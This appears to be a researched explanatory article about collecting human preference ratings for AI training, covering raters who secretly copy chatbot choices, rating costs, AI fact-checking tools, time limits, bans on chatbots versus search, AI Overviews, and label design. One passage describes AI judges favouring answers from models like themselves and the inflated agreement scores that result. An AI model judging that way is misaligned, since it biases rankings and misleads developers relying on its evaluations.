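At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed, copying would reverse the preference only on pairs where people were almost evenly split. Reversing the preference in this example would take a copying rate of just under 17%, and the rates that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for summaries are higher than that.

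A few workers seem to do most of the copying, so a project with few raters may have almost none or far more than the 1% average. For example, five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's comparisons. If one of them had copied a chatbot throughout, roughly a tenth of the dataset would have come from the chatbot.

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices bias the data toward the kinds of answers it tends to choose, whereas raters who click at random add noise, which makes a reward model less certain without favoring either answer. If the chatbot usually chooses long answers with many headings, the reward model will learn that people like them, and the next model will produce more of them.

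Copying also hides differences between people. The evidence comes from writing, where several teams have found that machine answers resemble each other more than human ones do. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that language models' answers were more uniform and more positive than human answers from before ChatGPT, especially when describing social groups. In the drone survey, the suspected AI answers typically covered four themes, while the other answers covered one. But the suspected answers expressed those themes in more similar ways, and rarely included requests to delete personal data, which people often wanted. A developer who uses ratings to learn how groups of people disagree would lose the same kind of information if some raters reported a chatbot's view.

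When the labels are used to rank finished models, copying can favor the model that raters consult. AI judges can favor text by models like themselves, as Findeis and colleagues found with computer programs. Suppose people like two chatbots equally, but 10% of the votes are copied from one of them, which prefers its own answers 70% of the time. That chatbot would win 52% of the votes instead of 50%. This small advantage could decide a close contest, and it would go to whichever chatbot was most popular with raters.

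Copying can also inflate AI judges' measured agreement with people, as openly showing raters AI suggestions does. If a judge agrees with people's own labels 75% of the time, but a tenth of the "human" labels are copied from the judge, its measured agreement rises to 77.5%.

Nobody has yet measured these effects in a real set of comparisons. Sehgal and colleagues cite simulations from survey research that suggest the direction of the error is hard to predict. In one, AI assistance in 10% of responses shrank the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In another, a lower rate of assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

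### If developers already use AI raters

The distinct harm of covert use is arguably mislabeling, because the developer mistakes a model's judgment for a person's. Developers openly train models on comparisons made by AI, so a label can't be harmful merely because a machine produced it. On factual questions, a chatbot may well be more accurate than the rater who consulted it. Google DeepMind's fact-checking tool was right more often than individual raters, and the machine-written summaries of 2023 kept more of the essential information than the human ones.

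This is largely right, and it explains why copying a chatbot's choice can be harmless in one project and damaging in another. A developer that only wants to know where the Euro 2024 final took place loses little except money, because it paid a person for an answer a chatbot could have supplied more cheaply. It also didn't choose the model or write its instructions, and can't repeat the judgment later. A developer that wants to know which of two poems people enjoy doesn't get the human preference it paid for.

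Mislabeling can also cause harm on factual questions, when a developer uses people to catch a model's mistakes. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the majority vote of unassisted raters beat the tool on sentences where its confidence was low. If those raters had secretly asked the same model, they would have repeated many of the errors they were there to correct. A different model might have done better, but the developer could have consulted it openly and kept its answers separate from the human ones.

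If mislabeling is the problem, accurate labels should solve much of it, because a developer who knew which choices came from a chatbot could give them less weight, analyze them separately or discard them. Of the 44 researchers in the 2026 survey who had noticed AI use, 12 kept suspected answers and labeled them. But they had to guess which answers to label, because workers seldom disclose AI use.

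Workers on Prolific have little financial reason to avoid AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI. Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended answers, so it would not have flagged a rating copied from AI.

Asking workers whether they used a language model doesn't reveal much either. In the second summarization study, strict checks identified 31 people who had almost certainly used one, for instance because they had pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted it. Xu and Malkin promised participants that their answer would not affect their pay, but all 150 people on Prolific said they hadn't used AI, including the five whose pasting suggested they had.

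## What looking things up costs in time and money

Checking an answer takes time even when somebody else has done the searching. WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes on average for each comparison, even though the answers came with quotations. At that pace, the project's 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Nakano and colleagues also paid people to research questions with WebGPT's browser and write answers, which took about 15 minutes per question. Comparing two finished answers therefore took about two-thirds as long as researching and writing one.

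The cost of ten minutes of rating depends heavily on who does it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour, or $2.50 for a ten-minute comparison. On December 5, 2026, the median rate advertised on the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*) was $50 an hour, or about $8.30 per comparison. Advertised rates aren't earnings, and the listings include coding and writing as well as rating.

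The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. For specialists in law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. So a developer's choice of platform can affect the bill more than a rule that doubles the time per judgment.

### Whether an AI tool saves raters time

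In the Google DeepMind experiments, raters judged single sentences, and even the raters without the AI tool could search the web. Jain and colleagues reported how many ratings people completed per hour in each round.

| Round | What people rated | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | All 1,918 sentences, without the tool | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second wave | 611 sentences on which the tool was less confident, most groups with the tool | 14.2 | 4.2 |
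| Repeat of the evidence version | The same 611 sentences, with quoted evidence | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Third wave | All 1,918 sentences, most groups with the tool | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The time per rating nearly doubled, but the tool may not be the reason, because the sentences and the raters changed between rounds. Raters in the third wave also had more practice and were more accurate, so they may have checked more carefully.

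The comparison within the second wave is fairer, because all ten groups worked on the same sentences. On the doubtful ones, every form of AI help made people slower than the group without it, and those who saw only search results took longest. The researchers suggest that people were reading the results carefully. The explanations that Si and colleagues tested saved people time, but readers accepted most of the model's mistakes, so when a tool saves a lot of time, it may be because people have stopped checking.

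### What it costs to match a journalist

In the news experiment that compared crowdworkers with journalists, raters earned $0.50 per article without research and $1 if they searched or reviewed links. *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), the first version of that study, estimated that matching one journalist would take eleven raters without research, costing $5.50 per article, or four raters with it, costing $4. The 2023 version (Resnick and colleagues) repeats the estimate.

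The figure of eleven doesn't match the main result in either version, which is that 7.7 raters without research were enough. The table applies the study's pay rates to its main results, rounding up to whole raters. Eight raters at $0.50 each cost $4, the same as four raters at $1 each.

| Target | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one journalist | $4 | $4 | $4 |
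| Match two journalists | more than $27 | $8 | $14 |
| Match three journalists | more than $27 | $16 | more than $54 |

Research didn't save money at the lowest standard, but it was by far the cheapest way to meet a higher one. The amounts marked "more than" are the cost of 54 raters, the study's largest panel. The last column leaves out the $1 that other raters had each already earned for finding the links.

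Whether searching raises or lowers the cost also depends on the articles. For political articles from the Facebook set, matching two journalists took about 15 raters with or without a search, so searching raised the cost from about $7.50 to $15. For articles from outside the mainstream, searching lowered the cost of matching one journalist from $8.50 to $4.

Searchers were also harder to recruit. At the study's qualification rates, a developer would have to test about 357 people to find 100 searchers, compared with 244 to find 100 raters who do no research. Resnick and colleagues thought it was too early to minimize costs and preferred to focus on quality, especially if the judgments would be used as training data or to help decide appeals.

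### More raters or better-informed ones

Developers who collect comparisons usually take a majority vote instead of averaging scores. If n raters judge independently, n is odd, and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Suppose a developer can afford eleven closed-book raters for each pair of answers, and each is independently right 65% of the time. Their majority will be right about 85% of the time. If research doubles the cost of a judgment, the same money pays for five open-book raters. Their majority will be right about 90% of the time if research raises each rater's accuracy to 75%, but only about 84% of the time if accuracy rises to 70%.

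The two plans are equally good when research raises each rater's accuracy from 65% to about 71%. If research triples the cost, the developer can afford only three raters, and each must be right about 76% of the time for the plans to remain equal. If research costs eleven times as much, as it might for a long answer about tax law, the developer can afford only one rater, who must be right 85% of the time.

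A six-point gain in accuracy seems achievable for simple questions of fact. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages were 14 points more accurate than those who saw only the claim. Looking things up would not make raters more accurate at choosing between two poems about a goldfish, so the money would be better spent on more raters.

### Mistakes that extra raters share

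The calculation overstates the accuracy of large panels because it assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. In practice, some wrong answers mislead most people. Suppose closed-book raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain misleading answers like the Munich one about the Euro 2024 final. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but a majority of eleven is now right only 74% of the time. Paying for 101 raters would raise that to just 75%, because the majority would almost always outvote the minority who are right about a misleading pair.

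If research helps only on the misleading pairs, raising accuracy there from 20% to 40% or 60%, average accuracy is 70% or 75%, as in the earlier calculation.

| Panel | Majority right if all pairs are equally difficult | Majority right if a quarter of the pairs are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven closed-book raters, 65% accurate on average | 85% | 74% |
| Five open-book raters, 70% accurate on average | 84% | 79% |
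| Five open-book raters, 75% accurate on average | 90% | 88% |

The option in the middle row would be a slightly worse purchase than eleven closed-book raters if all pairs were equally difficult, but it is clearly better when some are misleading. However, research may fail on the pairs where raters need it, for example because false pages dominate the search results. If research raised accuracy to about 93% on the ordinary pairs and left it at 20% on the misleading ones, average accuracy would again be 75%, but the majority of five raters would be right only 76% of the time. A developer should therefore test research on questions that most unaided raters get wrong before paying for it.

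Real raters seem to share mistakes. In the first wave of the Google DeepMind experiments, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, so a majority vote of five independent raters should have been right about 90% of the time. The actual figure, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the appendix. In the third wave, voting raised the accuracy of raters without the tool from 82.7% to only 85.8%, when three independent raters would have reached 92%. How the researchers broke ties may explain a little of the shortfall. All these raters could search the web, so research evidently doesn't remove shared mistakes.

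### Leaving the search to a machine

Human fact-checking is expensive, so developers automated it. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, an influential early attempt to have a language model check long answers with a search engine. *FactAlign* (2024), which trained models to be more factual, called detailed human checking "very costly" and used a checker modeled on SAFE and the earlier FActScore.

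FactAlign's checker split an answer into short statements and had GPT-3.5 write a search query for each. It then retrieved the most relevant passages, and GPT-3.5 marked each statement "Supported" or "Not Supported". The researchers searched Wikipedia instead of the whole web, partly to save money. As a result, the checker will mark a true statement "Not Supported" if Wikipedia doesn't cover it.

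The tool in the Google DeepMind experiments also drew on SAFE, and it could save human raters much of their time. Collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences took about 420 hours at the first wave's pace. Having people rate only the 280 sentences on which the tool had low confidence would take about 110 hours, even at the second wave's slower pace, and would raise accuracy from 80.6% to 89.3%.

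The developer would also have to pay for the tool. Jain and colleagues paid skilled raters to write the demonstrations used to train theirs, then ran it 50 times on each sentence, or 95,900 times in all. But a developer can reuse a trained tool on new sentences, while human ratings cost about the same every time.

### Deadlines that cancel the permission

A rater who gets a fixed fee per judgment earns less per hour by doing research. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and takes three minutes without a search, or $20 an hour. If checking the facts takes another three minutes, a conscientious rater earns $10 an hour. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by doubling the fee for research, and Nakano and colleagues avoided it in the WebGPT project by paying by the hour. Most of the WebGPT contractors who answered a survey said their pay was fair.

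Paying raters by the hour doesn't help much if they have too little time to look things up. Google's instructions for rating its chatbot, then called Bard, let raters rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search for some tasks. But they sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. Three minutes is enough to look up the venue of the Euro 2024 final, but not to check a page of medical advice carefully.

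Later raters had more time, but their time limits were also cut. Bansal (2025), in the Guardian investigation *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, described a rater on Google's Gemini models whose limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contains two such answers with ten checkable claims each, and each check takes one minute, the checks alone take 20 minutes, which is within the old limit but over the new one.

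In the union survey, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey covers several kinds of data work, and its publishers campaign for better conditions, so the exact share may not hold for raters in general. A Google Search rater from Oklahoma made the same complaint in Fortune (2024). The rater had a few minutes to label each search result, which was not enough, and spent unpaid hours waiting for tasks.

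Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Only 30% of the surveyed workers said they were paid when no tasks were available, and 26% waited more than eight hours a week. The median working week in the survey was 29 hours. Someone who works those hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours without pay makes less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google's contractor GlobalLogic paid its US raters $16 to $21 an hour, which is more than the survey's median. Outlook Business reported that full-time "super raters" initially earned $28 to $32, but GlobalLogic later hired others for less. Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact" its models. Even if so, rushed checking would make those measurements less reliable.

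Some rating work is less hurried. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), 科技迷M (2026) describes a writer who found work through the data company Mercor after seeing an advertisement for $45 an hour or more. She and hundreds of others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and each task took several hours. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started and then canceled it. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI's contractors read a user's request, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies.

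Paying raters a bonus can make them try harder without improving their research. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the accuracy bonus made people without the tool work more slowly, but their overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance.

Time limits may encourage raters to use language models secretly. A rater with 15 minutes to check two long answers can paste both into a chatbot and finish early, and the developer will see only that the judgment arrived on time. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A developer who wants raters to do real research has to allow enough time for careful checking and pay for all of it. It can also ask for some evidence of the work, such as the link that Resnick and colleagues required from their searchers.

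## Rules that allow some resources and forbid others

Developers can permit some kinds of help and forbid others. They can also control when raters do research, which questions it may influence, and what they record about it.

### Search engines allowed, chatbots forbidden

One common compromise lets raters search the web but not consult a chatbot. A rater can then find evidence that the Euro 2024 final was in Berlin, but still has to decide what that evidence proves and which answer is better.

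NVIDIA's raters, who compared AI answers, could use some resources but not others. For example, Wang and colleagues instructed them in the guidelines to mark an answer as outdated if it says that Spain has won the European Championship three times, because Spain won again in July 2024. A rater who doesn't follow soccer would need to search to notice the error.

The project's paper says raters could not use language models, while the guidelines printed with it forbid copying AI-generated content. A rater who asks a chatbot where the final was held and then picks the answer that says Berlin has broken the first rule but arguably not the second.

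*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. Its 15 raters, who worked for the data company Toloka, compared 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages. The published summary of their guidelines tells them to check facts in reliable sources and not to use AI to write their explanations, but it doesn't mention using AI to choose the better answer.

Several other well-known bans applied to people answering questions rather than judging answers. GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level science questions, and BrowseComp (2025), a set of difficult web searches, both let human solvers use the web but not AI assistants. HyperBrowseComp (2026) applied the same rule to students, who had an hour for each question. Help from chatbots would have distorted the researchers' measurements of how hard the questions were for people. These projects are precedents for the rule, but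 they don't show that it improves ratings.

To build SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had one person write each question and another answer it independently (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The question writers also judged four answers from OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and kept the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. They had to link to a supporting web page, but the paper mentions no ban on chatbots.

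Data firms' general policies cover many kinds of work. Handshake AI's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* requires people to do all submitted work without external AI tools. Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* forbids such tools unless a researcher asks for one. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample for people who rank AI answers, give ranking criteria but no rule on outside resources.

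Under any of these policies, a rater who read a match report and one who asked ChatGPT send the developer the same label for the Berlin answer. In summarization experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, just asking people not to use language models reduced their use only slightly.

### AI summaries above the search results

The rule also assumes that raters can tell a search engine from a chatbot. In 2024, Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by a version of Gemini, at the top of many results pages. It has since added AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026 in data from the analytics firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). Google has also built Gemini into Chrome, and Microsoft has built Copilot into Edge. Prolific bans both assistants by name, so a participant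 may have a forbidden tool in the same window as an ordinary web page.

How often a rater sees a summary depends heavily on the search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and 17% of four-word searches that weren't questions. So a rater who types "Where was the Euro 2024 final?" is more likely than not to see one, while a rater who types "Euro 2024 final venue" probably won't. The rates may differ for the things raters look up, because trending searches are mostly about sports and entertainment.

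Estimates of the AI summaries' quality vary too. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article, describes how the AI startup Oumi put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Google at the Times's request. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested health questions, many of them long and complicated.

| Test | Share of searches with an Overview | Accuracy | Support from cited pages |
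|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, trending searches, March–April 2026 | 13.7% | not measured | 89.0% of claims supported |
| Oumi, short factual questions, February 2026 | not reported | 91% of answers correct | 44% of correct answers fully supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues, health questions, September 2026 | 96.4% | 54.2% of available points for accuracy | about 56.7% of cited statements supported |

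The figures measure different things. An Overview could also lose points on the health score by leaving out something physicians wanted it to include, so the score of 54.2% doesn't mean that nearly half the statements were false. All three teams used AI systems to do most of the checking.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of its reference answers were faulty, so errors in the test could explain perhaps a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi counted as wrong. Oumi had measured 85% accuracy in October 2025, before Google upgraded the model. Between the two measurements, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%.

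A summary on a simple question is therefore usually right, but its links may not help a rater check it. One Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

Most people seem not to follow such links, though many read the summaries. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever read AI summaries in search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. Paid raters might be more careful, especially if the task requires them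 to open a source.

So a rater can obey a ban on chatbots and still read Gemini's conclusion in an Overview before any other evidence. This creates the same risk of anchoring as a verdict from an AI tool, but the developer doesn't know which raters saw an Overview. If the answers being compared also come from Gemini, the Overview may repeat a mistake that the rater is supposed to catch. The news experiments by Resnick and colleagues and by Aslett and colleagues took place before Google introduced Overviews, so they can't show how a search with one affects judgment.

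Developers could give raters a search page that shows only links. Agnoli and colleagues showed that this is technically feasible by using a commercial service to collect Google's ordinary results separately from its AI Overviews. It would also fit Jain and colleagues' finding that quoted evidence helped raters, while verdicts could mislead them. But it remains a proposal, and it would not stop raters from using a chatbot on their phones.

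Rules can also specify which steps a person must do. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) had people gather Canadian court cases to answer legal questions. They could use professional databases such as Westlaw, whose search the researchers acknowledged might involve AI, but they had to write the search terms and choose among the cases themselves. For the Euro 2024 pair, a similar rule would require the rater to open a match report and find the venue in it, even if the search page already showed an answer. Such a rule is easier to follow than a ban on AI, which raters can't always recognize, but *CanLegalRAGBench* didn't test whether its rule made people's work more accurate.

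### Judging before and after research

A developer who wants both a first impression and an informed judgment can ask for them in that order. The rater chooses an answer, does some research and chooses again, and the developer keeps both choices.

Suppose 100 raters judge the Euro 2024 pair this way, and 60 prefer the Munich answer before searching but 25 prefer it afterward.

| First choice | Munich after research | Berlin after research |
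|---|---|---|
| Munich (60 raters) | 23 | 37 |
| Berlin (40 raters) | 2 | 38 |

If one group of raters had searched and another had not, the developer would know only that the share choosing Munich was 35 points lower among the searchers. Comparing each rater's first and second choices also shows that research misled two people, who may have found a report of the semi-final. The developer can ask the 23 who stayed with Munich whether they missed the error or noticed it but didn't mind. It can use the first choices to predict what users will like at a glance and the second to train a model to be accurate.

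Aslett and colleagues had people judge news articles before and after searching, and found that some abandoned correct verdicts after they searched. Recording only the final verdicts would have hidden this. Their experiment lacked a control group, which a developer could add by asking some raters to reconsider without looking anything up.

The same order can be used with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's suggestions. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though people least liked the designs that reduced it most.

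Committing to a judgment first wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance in experiments by Recchia and colleagues, where participants knew little about the subjects. A rater with a strong first opinion may instead defend it against good evidence.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two AI answers, so the design is promising but untested for that task. It also costs more than a single judgment. A developer could first try it on a sample of pairs, see where research changes people's choices, and pay for research only on similar pairs.

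### Separate labels for fact and preference

When a single label covers both accuracy and style, a developer can't tell why the Munich answer won. Under Mercor's sample guidelines, raters give one ranking based on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-offs in writing. NVIDIA's raters also scored each answer's correctness on a five-point scale and could tick a box for incorrect information.

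Mikhailov and colleagues asked raters to compare two answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each, raters chose one answer or called a tie, and explained their decision in two or three sentences. In one example, a user asked what the actor Chris Tucker's first movie was. The rater called the two answers equally relevant, natural and safe, but preferred one for truthfulness and overall quality because it correctly named *House Party 3*.

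Raters called 72.4% of pairs a tie on truthfulness but only 13.8% a tie overall, so most overall preferences must have depended at least partly on something else. In 10.2% of pairs, raters preferred one answer on one quality and the other answer on a different quality, a conflict that a single label would hide. The Euro 2024 pair would probably be among these, since raters would prefer the Berlin answer on truthfulness and might prefer the Munich answer on naturalness.

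The same person gave all five labels, so liking one answer could have influenced how they judged its facts. Raters also seem to have used ties differently. On naturalness, they called a tie for 2.5% of the Hindi pairs but 95.1% of the French ones, although the requests were translations of the same set. The answers differed between languages, but probably not enough to explain that gap. Each pair has only one rater's labels, so we can't tell how much another rater would have agreed.

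Having different people check facts and give preferences, as in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoids some of this influence. For the Euro 2024 pair, a fact-checker would mark "Munich" as false, and someone else would say which answer reads better, without looking anything up.

The developer then has to combine the labels. A simple way is to train a reward model on the preferences and subtract a penalty for each false claim:

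reward = preference score − c × number of false claims

Suppose 70% of people prefer the Munich answer's writing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its preference score is about 0.85 higher than the Berlin answer's. The Berlin answer gets the higher combined reward only if c, the penalty for a false claim, is greater than 0.85. With c = 2, the Munich answer's combined reward is 1.15 lower, which corresponds to a 24% chance that it wins.

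Under this arrangement, the developer openly decides how much accuracy matters, instead of leaving each rater to decide privately. But the formula is crude because it penalizes a wrong city, which the user asked for, no more than a wrong minute for the winning goal. Raters who know that the final was in Berlin may also give the Munich answer a lower style score, which would count the same error twice. One suggestion is to show raters a version with the city corrected, which might prevent this.

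Separate labels are therefore an established way to collect data, but there is less evidence that they lead to better models. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking AI judges about each quality in a separate request made little difference on average to how well they matched people's choices, and made the match worse when the judges also had to explain their judgments. People may respond differently because, unlike AI judges, they can get tired when answering five questions at once.

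Raters took 12 minutes per pair on average and earned an average of $25 an hour, so each pair cost about $5. They had to reject any pair that required specialized knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. This rule kept the work manageable but excluded many of the answers for which careful research would have mattered most.

### Recording the sources

A rater who prefers the Berlin answer can paste in a link to a match report. Anyone who doubts the label can open the page and check the venue. If a rater's link leads to a report of Spain's semi-final in Munich, a reviewer can see why that rater chose the wrong answer. The rater who judged the Chris Tucker answers cited Wikipedia in this way.

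SimpleQA had stricter rules. The writer of each question supplied one source, and a second person who answered it independently supplied one to three more. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. After the researchers corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, 41 of these answers were still marked wrong. The question or reference answer was at fault in 28 cases, the third person's answer was incomplete in seven, and it contradicted the source they had cited in six.

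A rater can still misread a page they link to, but the link lets a reviewer find the mistake. The check can be quick because the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the search. If 5% of a rater's links fail to support their labels, a random sample of 60 links has about a 95% chance of including at least one that fails.

Two websites may not be independent sources, since one may have copied the other. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so errors in Wikipedia could have affected many of them. Reputable sources can also disagree. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and History.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

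A link to a source doesn't show how the rater found it. A rater can ask a chatbot for a verdict and paste in the page it cites. A link also leaves out any contrary evidence the rater saw and ignored. A browser extension could record every search and page, but it would be much more intrusive than asking for a link and still wouldn't show what raters read.

SimpleQA shows that recording sources makes errors easier to trace, but it doesn't show that it makes people more accurate. Resnick and colleagues also required a link from raters who searched, but had no group that searched without giving one. A developer could test whether requiring links improves accuracy by letting two groups research the same pairs of answers, requiring links from only one, and comparing both groups' choices with gold labels.
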